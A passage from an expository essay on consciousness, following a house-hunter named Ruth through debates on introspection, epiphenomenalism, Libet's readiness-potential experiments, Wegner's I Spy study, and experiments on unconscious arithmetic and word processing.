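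The tables may also have made the task easier than it is in real life. Each of the nine attributes had a name and its own row, whereas a real flat might appeal to Ruth because of a smell in the hallway that she never identifies. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who thought they had good insight into themselves were no more accurate than others.

These results are compatible with the stocking study, because hardly anyone would think of position on a table as an influence, and Morris and colleagues asked only about attributes that people could see and had been told to consider. But the results do count against generalizing from a few hidden influences to the view that people don't know why they make their choices. Research on quick, automatic likes and dislikes also challenges that view. Psychologists long assumed that people were unaware of these, but *Awareness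 of implicit attitudes revisited (2024)*, a meta-analysis, concludes that they are largely accessible to consciousness.

### Readable or conscious?

An accurate report does not prove that the choosing was conscious. A car's fuel gauge usually shows the fuel level accurately, but it does not supply the fuel. Ruth's weights might affect her choices unconsciously and leave traces that she can notice, such as a slight sinking feeling at every dark kitchen. After a hundred choices, she would remember which attributes had produced such feelings and how strongly, so she could estimate her weights well. She would also do better than an observer, who could see her choices but not her feelings.

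Carruthers, who holds that people always interpret themselves, could accept all of this, since his theory allows them more evidence about themselves than outsiders have. Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is more likely. They compare the difference to that between hearing a song in one's head and inferring that it must be there because one has been humming it. Their experiment cannot distinguish the two with certainty, and because people reported their weights only after choosing, it cannot show what they were conscious of while choosing.

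For some participants, though, the gauge is a poor comparison. In the studies with homes, about half the participants based every choice on one attribute. Someone who tells herself at the start to take the bigger home every time, and then does so a hundred times, is conscious of the rule before she chooses. The obvious explanation for her accurate report is that she remembers the rule she followed. A defender of the explanation view could say that an unconscious preference for space came first and the rule merely described it, but would need evidence that she would have chosen the same homes without the rule.

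For people who weighed several attributes, the evidence supports only a more modest conclusion, that they can know something about how they chose. Ruth may know that light counted for about twice as much as rent without having been conscious of any weighing, just as she can know that one suitcase is heavier than another without knowing how her muscles and nerves compared them. Morris and colleagues themselves doubt that people can observe the finer details of how the brain builds up support for an option.

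The same caution applies to false reports. If someone gives the wrong reason for choosing a face, she may have chosen it unconsciously, or she may have had a conscious reason that she forgot a few seconds later. Choice blindness experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they test what people say after they choose. Nor can they establish that people decide unconsciously before they begin to reason consciously, which the explanation view requires. The psychologist Daniel Wegner made a related claim about the feeling of willing an action, based on different experiments.

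Morris and colleagues suggest two ways to find out whether people really introspect. Experimenters could shift someone's weights with a subtle visual cue, whose effect she could not have predicted, and see whether she reports the change. Or they could teach people to attend to their thoughts while choosing, and see whether their reports improve. Experimenters would also have to see what people do with the information to find out whether being conscious of a weight affects the choice. If Ruth realised, after looking at a dozen flats, that she had been giving the journey to work almost no weight, she might decide that this was foolish and look at the flat by the station again.

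## Consciousness as an accompaniment with no effects

Suppose Ruth does notice that she has been ignoring the journey to work, and goes back to the flat near the station. It seems obvious that noticing made her go. Epiphenomenalists deny this, because they hold that experiences have no effects.

People often confuse epiphenomenalism with two weaker claims. The philosopher David Rosenthal defends the first, that thoughts have effects but being conscious adds very little to them. The second is that a conscious intention comes too late to start the movement that follows it, which is how people usually interpret Benjamin Libet's experiments on the timing of intentions. Neither claim implies that consciousness has no effects. An intention that comes too late to move Ruth's hand might still affect what she remembers or does next.

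The three claims also need different evidence. Experimenters can test the claim about timing by finding out when an intention becomes conscious. To test Rosenthal's claim, they have to compare a conscious thought with an unconscious one that has the same content. Epiphenomenalism is much harder to test, because nobody can remove an experience and leave the brain unchanged.

### The steam whistle

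The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley thought that an animal's consciousness was related to its body as a steam whistle is to a locomotive. The whistle accompanies the locomotive's work but has no influence on its machinery. This comparison, from *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), is the best-known image of epiphenomenalism.

Part of Huxley's evidence came from frogs with the front of the brain removed, which he took to be unconscious. They could still hop and swim, and they avoided a book placed in the way of their jump. He also described a brain-injured man, called F., who had spells in which he seemed unaware of most of his surroundings. During one spell, F. was writing a letter on a stack of paper when someone pulled away the top sheet, and he continued at the same place on the next one. After this had happened several times, he signed an otherwise blank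 sheet, "read" it through with his lips moving, and made corrections exactly where the missing words would have needed them. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove whether F. was conscious.

Huxley argued that changes in the brain clearly cause experiences, as when a pinprick causes pain, but he saw no evidence that experiences cause changes in the brain. He thought this was true of people as well as frogs. In his view, when Ruth reaches for the phone, her feeling of willing the movement is a sign of the brain state that causes the movement. He still considered people free, as a greyhound off its leash is free to chase a hare, because they can do what they want.

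Huxley also quoted the eighteenth-century naturalist Charles Bonnet, who imagined a soul that is "a mere spectator of the movements of its body" but believes it causes them. Bonnet's soul is literally a viewer, like the one in the "movie theatre" picture. Huxley's own view doesn't need a viewer, only experiences that have no effects.

The frogs and F. are weak evidence for that view. At most they show that a body can do complicated things without consciousness. It doesn't follow that consciousness has no effect when it is present, just as people's ability to walk downstairs in the dark doesn't show that light makes no difference when it is on. The whistle is also an imperfect comparison, since a real one uses up steam and gets people off the track. Huxley said only that the whistle does not affect the engine, whereas epiphenomenalism holds that consciousness affects nothing at all.

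### What a thought gains by being conscious

In *Consciousness and its function*, Rosenthal (2008) asks whether thoughts, desires and intentions become more useful by being conscious, leaving perception aside. He separates this from the question of whether having them is useful. It is obviously useful for Ruth to be awake and to have thoughts about the rent, whether or not it also helps that those thoughts are conscious.

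Other philosophers had argued that consciousness does help people reason. David Armstrong argued that to solve a problem, a person must consciously consider several responses and choose among them. Sydney Shoemaker argued that people can correct their own reasoning only if they have beliefs about their beliefs. If Ruth believes that she can afford the hill but has a budget that rules it out, she seems to need some awareness of both before she can resolve the conflict. Rosenthal answers that people usually adjust their reasoning without monitoring it, and that going through the steps consciously is often slow and awkward.

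Rosenthal also argues more generally that thinking can be rational without being conscious. Thoughts are rational if their contents fit together in the right way, as when the belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry lead someone to take an umbrella. Thoughts have contents whether or not they are conscious, and they are useful only if their effects follow those contents fairly closely. Rosenthal therefore sees no reason to expect consciousness to add much.

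The last step is too quick, because even if an unconscious thought has some of the right effects, a conscious one may have many more. Workspace theorists claim this because they think broadcast lets a content reach processes it could not otherwise influence. Rosenthal's argument shows that rationality does not by definition depend on consciousness, but experiments are needed to find out how much consciousness adds in practice.

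Rosenthal says he is not an epiphenomenalist. He accepts that a thought's being conscious has effects, but thinks they are too small and varied to bring any regular benefit. He attributes the large number of conscious thoughts to other useful abilities, some of which involve language.

### A story for other people

The psychologists David Oakley and Peter Halligan accept epiphenomenalism. In *Chasing the Rainbow* (2017), they divide consciousness into its contents, which they call the personal narrative, and the experience of those contents, which they call personal awareness. They hold that non-conscious systems produce the whole narrative, and that awareness accompanies it as a rainbow accompanies sunlight passing through rain.

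In this account, a non-conscious executive system selects the results of brain activity that matter most for the current task and combines them into a continuous story about the self. The story leaves out nearly all of the brain activity that produced those results. It includes an intention shortly before each deliberate movement, which makes the self appear to be in charge. The executive system stores some of the story in memory and passes some of it on to other people through speech, gestures, writing or art. Some of this becomes part of their culture, where people who never met the person it came from can use it.

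Oakley and Halligan think the ability evolved because of this sharing. If Ruth tells her sister why she is going back to the flat by the station, her sister can predict where Ruth will be on Saturday, or warn her about the trains. Their theory gives conscious contents a social purpose, as do theories on which people reason in order to persuade one another. But they think the benefit comes entirely from telling the story, not from experiencing it. They think asking what awareness is for is as misguided as asking what a rainbow is for.

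One illustration comes from the children's author Enid Blyton, who said she sat down at her typewriter and waited for the first sentence to come. Sometimes a character made a joke that she felt she could never have thought of herself. Her description fits the idea that people are conscious of the products of their thinking but not the process. However, it doesn't show that her experience of the joke had no effect on what she wrote next.

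Oakley and Halligan acknowledge that the narrative in their account resembles Baars's broadcast. Unlike him, they treat it as an end product with no processing power of its own. Yet they also say that the executive system stores the narrative, refers back to it when planning, and shares it with others. The information in it therefore has many effects. In Block's terms, that information is access conscious, and only phenomenal consciousness has no effects. Someone who believes that conscious thinking just is the use of such information could accept much of their account and still say that Ruth thinks consciously.

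### Libet's clock

Oakley and Halligan also rely on the experiments that Libet began publishing in the early 1980s. He asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, while they watched a spot travel round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. During the task, electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that comes before voluntary movements.

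According to *Action fluency and conscious intention* (Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard, 2026), people reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before they moved, on average, and the readiness potential began about 300 milliseconds before the reported urge. Libet concluded that the brain starts such movements unconsciously. Most of Kozuch and Nichols's students had expected to know of such a decision sooner.

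*Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* explains that Libet thought people could still consciously veto a movement that had begun unconsciously. A veto would be an effect of consciousness, so Libet was not an epiphenomenalist, and the usual reading of his results allows consciousness to influence what people do.

It is also unclear whether the participants decided unconsciously. They had consciously agreed to flex a wrist before the recording began, and *The performance of mind* argues that the only thing they learned late was exactly when they would do it. If Ruth decides on Monday to ring the letting agent on Friday, her decision is conscious even if an unconscious process determines exactly when she picks up the phone.

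The reported times are doubtful too. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes an experiment in which a magnetic pulse to part of the brain 200 milliseconds after a movement led people to report an earlier intention. In another, a tone played 5 to 60 milliseconds after people pressed a button made the press seem later than it was, and they also reported a later intention. These results suggest that the reported time of an intention depends partly on events after the movement, not only on when the intention became conscious. As with colour phi, nobody can tell from these reports whether the later event changed the experience or only the memory of it.

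### Waiting for a threshold

Libet's conclusion also requires the readiness potential to begin when the brain decides to move. In 2012 the neuroscientists Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed instead that much of it might come from random fluctuations in brain activity. In their model, called a leaky stochastic accumulator, activity rises and falls until it crosses a threshold and triggers a movement.

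If *x* is the level of activity, the model can be written as follows:

change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*) × time step + random noise

Here *I* is a steady push towards moving, which might come from the instruction to move at some point, and *k* sets how quickly activity leaks away. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, give 0.11 for *I*, 0.5 for *k* and 0.298 for the threshold. Without noise, activity would settle where the push and the leak balance, at 0.11/0.5 = 0.22. This is below the threshold, so the person would never move. The steady push brings activity close enough to the threshold for a random fluctuation to carry it over.

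This can explain why the average recording looks like a gradual build-up. Researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average what came before. Because every recording ends with activity crossing the threshold, the average slopes up towards it, even if no preparatory process began at the start of the slope. Similarly, someone who looked only at the days before floods would find that the river had usually been rising, although it rises and falls all year.

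Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene tested this by interrupting people with clicks at unpredictable moments and asking them to press a button as fast as they could. The quickest responses tended to follow a slow build-up like the readiness potential. The participants could not have been preparing for a click they could not predict, so their brain activity probably happened to be close to the threshold already.

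Using this model, *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* places the decision to move about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report the urge. The long unconscious head start in Libet's results then largely disappears. This removes an argument that the conscious intention comes too late to start the movement, but it is not evidence that the intention does so by pushing the activity over the threshold.

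Fluctuations may not be the whole explanation either. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for a visual target and compared the times they chose to skip the wait with the times they were instructed to. Brain activity varied less from one occasion to the next before the chosen skips, which suggests some consistent preparation. The accumulator model could reproduce this only with the extra assumption that the noise decreases before such actions.

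The readiness potential may have little to do with decisions like Ruth's. In 2019 Uri Maoz, Liad Mudrik and two colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of charities. Some choices were deliberate, because they could affect which charity received $1,000. Others were arbitrary, because both charities would receive $500 regardless. The usual readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices but was absent or much weaker before deliberate ones. An unconscious process might still have settled the deliberate choices without producing this signal, but Libet's results cannot be evidence for such a process if the signal they depend on is missing.

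### Interrupting an intention

Recent experiments avoid the clock by interrupting people before they act. Gavenas and colleagues asked 24 students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. In some rounds a tone signalled that they should not press it, and they then said whether they had been preparing to. In about a quarter of these rounds, they pressed the key within 200 milliseconds of the tone, presumably because it was too late to stop.

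The team analysed the brain recordings of 20 of these students, excluding the rounds in which they failed to stop. Activity before the tone was much the same whether or not people said they had been preparing. The data were about eleven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. A difference appeared when the team added the failures to stop to the rounds where people reported preparing. Some earlier studies that linked the readiness potential to conscious intentions may therefore have been detecting movements that people could no longer prevent.

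The longer the students had waited, the more likely they were to report preparing, so their answers were not random. Gavenas and colleagues could reproduce the results with the accumulator model if they assumed that the answers depended on whether activity kept rising during the 200 milliseconds after the tone. If that is right, what people say about an intention depends partly on what happens in the brain after they are asked, and not only on the state they were already in.

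Huang and colleagues reached a different result with a more natural task. In two experiments, they analysed data from 51 touch-typists who typed as many examples as they could of a category such as animals. Between words, a tone sometimes interrupted them, and they said whether they had been about to type another word and, if so, which one. The researchers used each person's usual pauses to estimate when the next word would have begun. People became more likely than not to report an intention about 1.1 seconds before that time in the first experiment and 1.3 seconds before it in the second.

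This is much earlier than Libet's 200 milliseconds, although the estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 1.8 seconds in the first experiment. A typist who has thought of "otter" may also say that she was about to type it when she does not yet intend to move a finger. Still, if people can report what they are about to do a second in advance, the intention may exist early enough to influence the action.

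Unlike Gavenas and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that activity resembling the readiness potential was stronger when people reported an intention. The tasks may explain the disagreement, since choosing a word gives people a definite plan to report, whereas pressing a key at random does not. Huang and colleagues also think people become aware of an intention only after the brain has begun preparing one hand to move. The intention could still help cause the movement, just as a domino knocked over by the one before it can knock over the next.

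### The board and the swan

Wegner asked why people feel that their thoughts cause their actions. In his theory, they infer this from three clues: the thought comes just before the action, it matches the action, and nothing else seems to have caused the action. In *Who Is the Controller of Controlled Processes?*, Wegner (2005) compares the resulting feeling to an estimate that can be wrong.

He and Thalia Wheatley had tested the first clue in 1999, in what they called the I Spy experiment. Each of 51 students sat opposite someone who seemed to be another participant but was working for the experimenters. They both rested their fingertips on a small board attached to a computer mouse and moved a cursor slowly around a picture of about 50 toys. About every 30 seconds they stopped the cursor, and the student rated from 0 to 100 how much he or she had intended that stop.

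The students also heard words through headphones. In four of the rounds, the experimenters' partner secretly forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy. The student heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. Students rated the forced stops as more intended when they heard the name 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when they heard it at the other two times. The average intention rating was 52 for forced stops and 56 for stops the students were free to make.

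The evidence for the effect of timing comes from very little data. The partner could not always force the stop, so each of the four timings had only 27 to 40 usable ratings, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four. Wegner's later experiments tested the same theory with different methods instead of repeating this one. In one, people looked in a mirror at someone else's hands, placed where their own would normally be. They felt more in control of the hands if they heard the instructions for each movement in advance.

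Because 52 and 56 are so close, it is also unclear what the students were reporting. They had their hands on the board and knew that two people were moving it. A middling score might mean "we did this together", which was reasonable to believe and partly true. Hearing the word may have led them to look for the swan and welcome the stop when it came, without making them feel that the thought had moved the board.

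There is better evidence for the opposite mistake. People can certainly do something without feeling that they willed it. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand of someone who cannot speak while that person supposedly types. When researchers asked the two of them different questions, the answers fit the questions the helper had heard. The helpers were doing the typing, though they sincerely believed they were not.

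None of this shows that conscious intentions do nothing. People may sometimes feel they caused something they didn't, but that doesn't mean their intentions never cause their actions. Wegner's theory explains when people feel that they willed something, and he says it is "mute on whether thought does cause action". It may not explain all of that feeling. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* points out that people's sense of control also depends on how well the brain predicts the sensations a movement will produce, and an inference made afterwards cannot easily replace this prediction.

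### Plans that take effect later

Libet and Wegner both studied the moment of acting. Roy Baumeister, E. J. Masicampo and Kathleen Vohs argued in 2011 that psychologists should look instead at what people think beforehand. They reviewed experiments that randomly assigned people different things to think about and then measured their behaviour. In one, students who imagined studying for an exam did better than those who imagined getting a good mark. Baumeister and his colleagues concluded that conscious thoughts do cause behaviour, though usually after a delay and with the help of unconscious processes.

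Some of the clearest results come from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's work on if-then plans, which specify when and where a person will do something. Ruth might decide that if she has finished breakfast on Friday, then she will ring the agent. *Why Cognitive Sciences Do Not Prove That Free Will Is an Epiphenomenon* describes a study of women who intended to examine their breasts for lumps in the next month. All of those whom the experimenters asked to write down a time and place examined themselves, compared with 53% of the others. In another study, people recovering from drug addiction had to write a CV by the end of the day. In the group that planned when and where to write it, 80% did so, compared with none of the group that planned when and where to have lunch. Both groups had made a plan, so the difference probably came from what the plan was about.

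These plans seem to work largely by making the later action automatic. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* reviews experiments in which people decide as quickly as they can whether a string of letters is a word. They respond faster to words connected to the situation in their plan, which suggests that the plan has made the situation easier to recognise. Putting down her cup on Friday may prompt Ruth to ring the agent without further deliberation.

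So a conscious intention could come too late to start the movement of Ruth's hand, and her conscious planning on Thursday could still be the reason she rang. The results count strongly against the idea that what people think beforehand makes no difference. They bear less directly on Rosenthal's claim, because the experiments did not compare people who made a plan consciously with people who made the same one unconsciously. It might be impossible to make such a plan unconsciously, but the experiments did not test that either.

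Experiments cannot refute epiphenomenalism. Asking people to make a plan changes both what they experience and what happens in their brains. If they then carry out the plan, such as making a phone call, an epiphenomenalist can say that the brain activity led to the call and that the experience merely came with it. A better-designed study would not remove this difficulty, because any instruction, drug or magnetic pulse that changes an experience also changes the brain. The choice between this explanation and one in which the experience helped cause the call therefore depends on philosophical arguments.

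### Why would anyone mention experience?

The main argument for epiphenomenalism starts from physics. When Ruth picks up the phone, activity in her nerves and muscles is enough to explain the movement, and earlier physical events explain that activity. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that a separate mental cause would therefore either duplicate what the physical cause already does or contribute nothing. If Ruth's experience is something more than her brain activity, it seems to have no effect on her hand.

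The main argument against epiphenomenalism starts from the fact that people talk about their experiences.

1. If epiphenomenalism is true, experiences have no effects.
2. Saying "my fingers hurt" is a physical event.
3. So the pain never contributes to anyone's saying that it hurts.
4. So people would say exactly the same things about their experiences if the same brain activity occurred without any experience.

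Huxley's essay and *Chasing the Rainbow* are physical objects, so according to the theory they defend, no experience influenced a word of them. If people would describe their experiences the same way whether or not they had any, it is hard to see how those descriptions can be evidence that experiences exist.

The comparison with a rainbow fails here. People talk about rainbows because light from the raindrops reaches their eyes. If a rainbow had no effects, nobody would have seen one or asked what it was for.

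Oakley and Halligan accept the third step. They say that when people talk about their awareness, the words come from the brain's narrative, and awareness plays no part in causing them. This is consistent, but it does not explain why the narrative should describe awareness correctly. Graziano and colleagues also trace what people say about experience to information in the brain, and conclude that people's certainty about their experience is poor evidence. Since Oakley and Halligan also deny that awareness helps to produce the description of it, they need a reason to trust that description.

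The philosopher Frank Jackson, then an epiphenomenalist, argued in 1982 that one effect can be evidence of another effect of the same cause. Someone who reads a football result in one newspaper can be confident that another newspaper reports the same result, although neither copied the other, because the match caused both reports. Similarly, if activity in Ruth's brain causes both her pain and her words, her words can be good evidence of her pain even though the pain did not cause them.

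We can infer one effect of a common cause from another once we know that the two go together. Someone who reads about a match in one newspaper can trust that the other reports it too, because people have often seen both reports. But if someone doubts whether a certain kind of brain activity produces pain, another person's saying "it hurts" cannot settle the matter, because that person would have said it either way if pain has no effects. An epiphenomenalist can answer that each person at least knows about her own pain directly, by having it. David Chalmers has defended a view of this kind, on which an experience can be part of a person's belief about it without causing that belief.

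That may explain how Ruth knows that her fingers hurt now. Her memory of the pain tomorrow is harder to explain, because it will depend on traces that the brain activity left, and the pain added nothing to them. Even if she knows about her pain directly, this knowledge doesn't influence what she says about it. One can accept all this without contradiction, but it is a serious drawback for a theory that began as an attempt to explain what consciousness does.

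William James raised another difficulty in 1890. Burns hurt and food is pleasant when a person is hungry, which makes sense if pain and pleasure affect behaviour. If they had no effects, evolution could not have favoured animals whose feelings matched what was good for them, and burns might as well have felt pleasant. Jackson replied that evolution can produce useless side effects of useful traits. A polar bear's coat must be heavy to be warm, although the weight itself does not help the bear. This explains how pain could exist without being useful, but not why the feeling that accompanies harm is unpleasant.

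Anyone who finds these consequences unacceptable has to answer Kim's argument. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, object that physics describes how one state follows another but does not identify which events are causes. Identifying causes also requires knowing what an intervention would change. So even if physical laws fix everything Ruth does, a description of her brain as a whole might identify causes that a description of its parts leaves out. They propose a model in which a system's overall state controls its components through feedback. This might explain how large-scale organisation can have effects, but it does not establish that experience has any, and they take no position on felt qualities considered by themselves.

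A simpler answer is that an experience is the brain activity itself, not an extra event alongside it. Then Kim's argument gives no reason to deny that experience has effects, and Ruth says her fingers hurt because they hurt. Many philosophers doubt that brain activity could be the same thing as what pain feels like, and the identity needs a defence. But it makes sense of what people say about their experiences, which epiphenomenalism does not. It also allows Ruth's experience of the morning light to influence her choice, although it leaves open whether the brain activity would have had the same influence if it had stayed unconscious.

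## How much thinking can be done unconsciously?

Suppose the advertisement for the flat on the hill includes a service charge in print so faint that Ruth never consciously sees it. Could her brain still add the charge to the rent and turn her against the flat? She does consciously see the rent, which raises a different question. When she reads it and then feels that the flat costs too much, is she conscious of the steps in between?

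People who ask how clever the unconscious is often confuse these two questions. Experiments that keep a word or number out of people's awareness and test whether they can reason about it address only the first. If people fail, that suggests they have to be conscious of what they are reasoning about, but the reasoning itself may still be unconscious. Similarly, jurors may consider only the evidence they heard in open court, but they deliberate in private. Baars's theory also predicts this, since his unconscious specialists can work together only on information that consciousness has made available to them, and their work remains unconscious.

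*Activation of the intermediate sum in intentional and automatic calculations* describes an experiment in which people saw a pair of digits, such as 4 + 3, followed by a single digit, and had to say whether it had been one of the pair. They took longer to reject 7 than 9, so they seem to have added the digits, even though nobody had asked them to and adding could only slow them down. The 7 may have come to mind briefly, but even then they would have been conscious of the sum and not of the adding. Elsabbagh, Wright-Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *The habituation of higher-order conscious processes*, call this a recurring idea in psychology and note that the results often enter consciousness involuntarily.

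All the digits in that experiment were plainly visible. The dispute is mostly about things that people do not see.

### Sums that nobody saw

The psychologist Ran Hassin has defended the most ambitious answer to the first question, that unconscious processes can perform every basic function that conscious ones can. *Definitely maybe* calls reading and effortful arithmetic a particularly strong test of this principle. In 2012 Asael Sklar, Hassin and colleagues reported that people could do both unconsciously.

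Sklar and colleagues used continuous flash suppression, which presents an image to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other. People see only the patterns, sometimes for several seconds, whereas ordinary masking works only if the hidden image is very brief. In one experiment, the hidden image was an equation such as "9 − 3 − 4 =". A number then appeared in plain view, and people responded to it faster if it was the answer, 2, than if it was 3 or 5. Sklar and colleagues concluded that solving equations does not require consciousness. They found the effect for subtractions but not for additions, even though most people find additions easier.

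In *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data. The original analysis had allowed for differences between people but not between the visible numbers, some of which may be quicker to respond to. When they allowed for both, the evidence became weaker. Another team had meanwhile reported a successful replication, although it found the effect for additions and not for subtractions, the reverse of the original result. According to Snopes (2017), Moors and Hesselmann discovered a coding error in that study too. Once they corrected it, neither effect remained, and the team retracted its paper.

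The psychologist David Shanks raised a more general problem in *Regressive research*. Only three of Sklar's nine experiments included an objective test of whether people could see the hidden material. Researchers often use such a test to pick out the participants who could not. Suppose everyone can see enough to get 55% of the answers right on average. On a test with 40 questions, about a third of them will still score 50% or less through bad luck. If a researcher keeps only that third, the group will look unaware, but its members would average 55% if they took the test again. Their faint awareness could explain an apparently unconscious effect.

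Some of the reading experiments have a separate weakness, because they measured how quickly a hidden phrase came into view. *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* (Palgi, Bester-Arest and colleagues, 2025) explains that most researchers no longer accept this measure as evidence of unconscious processing, since the difference in speed could arise after people begin to see the phrase. So the claim that people can work out sums they have not seen has little support left, although no experiment has shown it to be impossible.

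### Would you hire John?

Studies of unseen stimuli use different hiding methods and different tasks, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* by hiding words the same way throughout and varying only the reasoning.

Each of 40 Polish speakers made 60 decisions, 20 at each of three levels of difficulty. At the simplest level, people first read that they would learn whether Edward was clever or stupid. The words "Edward is" appeared, and then "clever" or "stupid" flashed for about 32 milliseconds between strings of random letters. People had to say at once whether they would advise a friend to hire him. At the middle level, they first read that Mary wanted to hire a physicist, and the flashed word described John as a physicist or an accountant, so they had to combine that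 word with what they had read. At the hardest level, Mary wanted someone with a science degree, so people also had to infer that a physicist would have one.

| Decision | Correct answers | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden word alone | 57.9% | Data 187 times likelier if people beat chance |
| Hidden word and context | 54.2% | Data 8 times likelier if people beat chance |
| Hidden word, context and inference | 52.3% | Data 2.3 times likelier if people were guessing |

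When the final word was clearly visible, people chose correctly 94% of the time. In a separate test, they tried to tell hidden words from made-up ones and were right 51% of the time, which is consistent with guessing.

The scores seem to decline steadily as the reasoning gets harder, but Remiszewski and colleagues warn against concluding that the last two levels differ. When they compared those levels directly, the data were more than three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

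A weak signal could also explain the decline, as it could explain why Sackur and Dehaene's participants failed to chain two operations on a masked digit. If the hidden word registered about one time in six and people guessed the rest of the time, they would average 58% on the simplest decisions, and there would be little information available for the harder ones.

Palgi and colleagues studied a simpler ability than inference, that of registering whether two unseen objects are related (a camera and a tripod) or unrelated (fireworks and chewing gum). In their first two experiments, one pair of pictures flashed for 33 milliseconds, and people then judged whether the objects in a second, visible pair were related. When 12 people could see the first pair, they answered 164 milliseconds faster on average if the pairs matched (both related or both unrelated). For 25 people who could not see the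 first pair, the average times were 1,415 milliseconds when the pairs matched and 1,414 when they did not.

Response times might miss a faint effect, so the team also recorded brain waves. They looked for the N400, a wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a stimulus and is stronger when meanings do not fit together. Each picture appeared for 30 milliseconds, and the researchers controlled whether people saw it by changing the gap before the mask. With a gap of 200 milliseconds, 12 people saw most of the pairs, and the wave differed between related and unrelated ones. With a gap of 10 milliseconds, the team found no difference in a group of 24 people or in another of 45. For the larger group, they had chosen the most clearly related and unrelated pairs and used a weaker mask, to give an unconscious effect the best chance of appearing. A computer program that could classify the pairs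 from the brain activity of people who saw them also failed with people who did not.

So seeing the objects matters, but it is less clear that relating them is the step that requires consciousness. The masks may have kept people's brains from identifying any of the objects, leaving nothing to relate. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to show that a single hidden object still affected people, and they acknowledge that they did not. One of them, Liad Mudrik, had earlier reported that people unconsciously register when an object does not belong in a scene, but she later took part in a larger study that failed to find the effect.

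### Two tests and a missing comparison

To demonstrate unconscious processing, researchers have to show that people were unaware of a stimulus and that it affected them. They usually run a test for each. In the first, people try to identify the stimulus and do not score significantly above chance. In the second, their response times or brain activity differ significantly from one stimulus to another. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Streicher, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that it does not follow from these two results that the brain registered more than the person could report.

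They illustrate the mistake with an experiment in which 43 people tried to tell masked faces from masked houses. A number called *d′* (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well someone can tell two things apart. A *d′* of 0 means guessing, and a *d′* of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct. The participants' answers had a *d′* of 0.02, which was not significantly above zero. A computer program that classified the pictures from the participants' brain activity had a *d′* of about 0.08, which was significantly above zero. By the usual reasoning, the brain had distinguished faces from houses unconsciously.

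But the difference between the two numbers is only 0.06. Given the uncertainty in both, the true difference could plausibly be anything from −0.02 to 0.14, which includes zero. In percentages, the two results are roughly 50.4% and 51.6% correct. Similarly, if two students score 49 and 51 in an exam with a pass mark of 50, only the second passes, but the gap is too small to conclude that the second knows more.

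Streicher and colleagues made this comparison for 80 experimental conditions from 16 brain-scanning studies that had all claimed to find unconscious processing. Brain activity had a significantly higher *d′* than people's answers in eight conditions and a significantly lower *d′* in two. When the researchers had to make assumptions, they chose ones that favoured the original claims. The largest of the eight differences came from a study in which only five people took the awareness test.

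The other 72 conditions may still have involved unconscious processing. Scanners measure brain activity indirectly and with a lot of noise, so the brain could register far more about a face than a scanner can detect. Some researchers object that the comparison has too little statistical power. Streicher and colleagues answer that low power is no reason to return to a faulty method. Measurements of what people could see are often the least precise, and researchers could improve them cheaply by giving people longer tests outside the scanner. Their criticism applies only to studies that tested what people could identify, not to those that asked people whether they had seen anything.

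We can roughly make the same comparison using the published averages from Remiszewski's experiment. If we treat the two scores as independent, people did about 7 percentage points better on the simplest decisions than on the awareness test, with a plausible range of about 2.5 to 11. On decisions that also required context, they did about 3 points better, and the range just includes zero. The comparison is imperfect because the tests asked about different things. But it gives stronger support to the claim that people can use the meaning of an unseen word than to the claim that they can combine that meaning with something else.

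Defenders of unconscious processing also reply that averages can hide real effects. If a hidden number speeds up half the participants by 20 milliseconds and slows down the other half by the same amount, the average effect is zero even though the number affected everyone. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* (Yaron, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases among 26 negative results from eight studies. One method split each person's trials randomly into two halves, many times over, and counted how often both halves showed an effect in the same direction. If a hidden stimulus reliably slows someone down, the halves should usually agree. This test found an effect in two of the 26 cases, and so did a second test based on the size of each person's effect. Three other methods found none.

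The same two tests found hidden individual effects in 62% and 69% of 136 negative results from other areas of psychology. Most of those results were about whether people felt more confident when giving one answer than another, and people may well have different habits there, so the contrast is less impressive than it looks. Among the 15 results from more typical experiments on perception and attention, the tests found effects in five and six, which is still a much higher proportion than two in 26. The studies of unconscious processing were mostly small, so the tests could easily have missed an effect in any one of them. But Yaron and colleagues calculate that the tests should have found more effects if even an eighth of the datasets contained one.

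### Stories under anaesthetic

Researchers still report that people can process the meaning of single words unconsciously. For example, *Unaware processing of words activates experience-derived information in conceptual-semantic brain networks* describes activity in brain networks for meaning when people were unaware of the words. The most striking recent evidence comes from patients under general anaesthetic, who should not have been conscious of anything.

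For *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus* (2026), researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas recorded from individual neurons during epilepsy surgery, using fine probes in the hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory. Seven patients were anaesthetised with propofol, according to Particle.news' *Under Anesthesia, the Human Hippocampus Parses Language and Anticipates Words*. The team first played a series of tones with an occasional odd one. The neurons responded differently to the odd tones, and the difference grew over about ten minutes.

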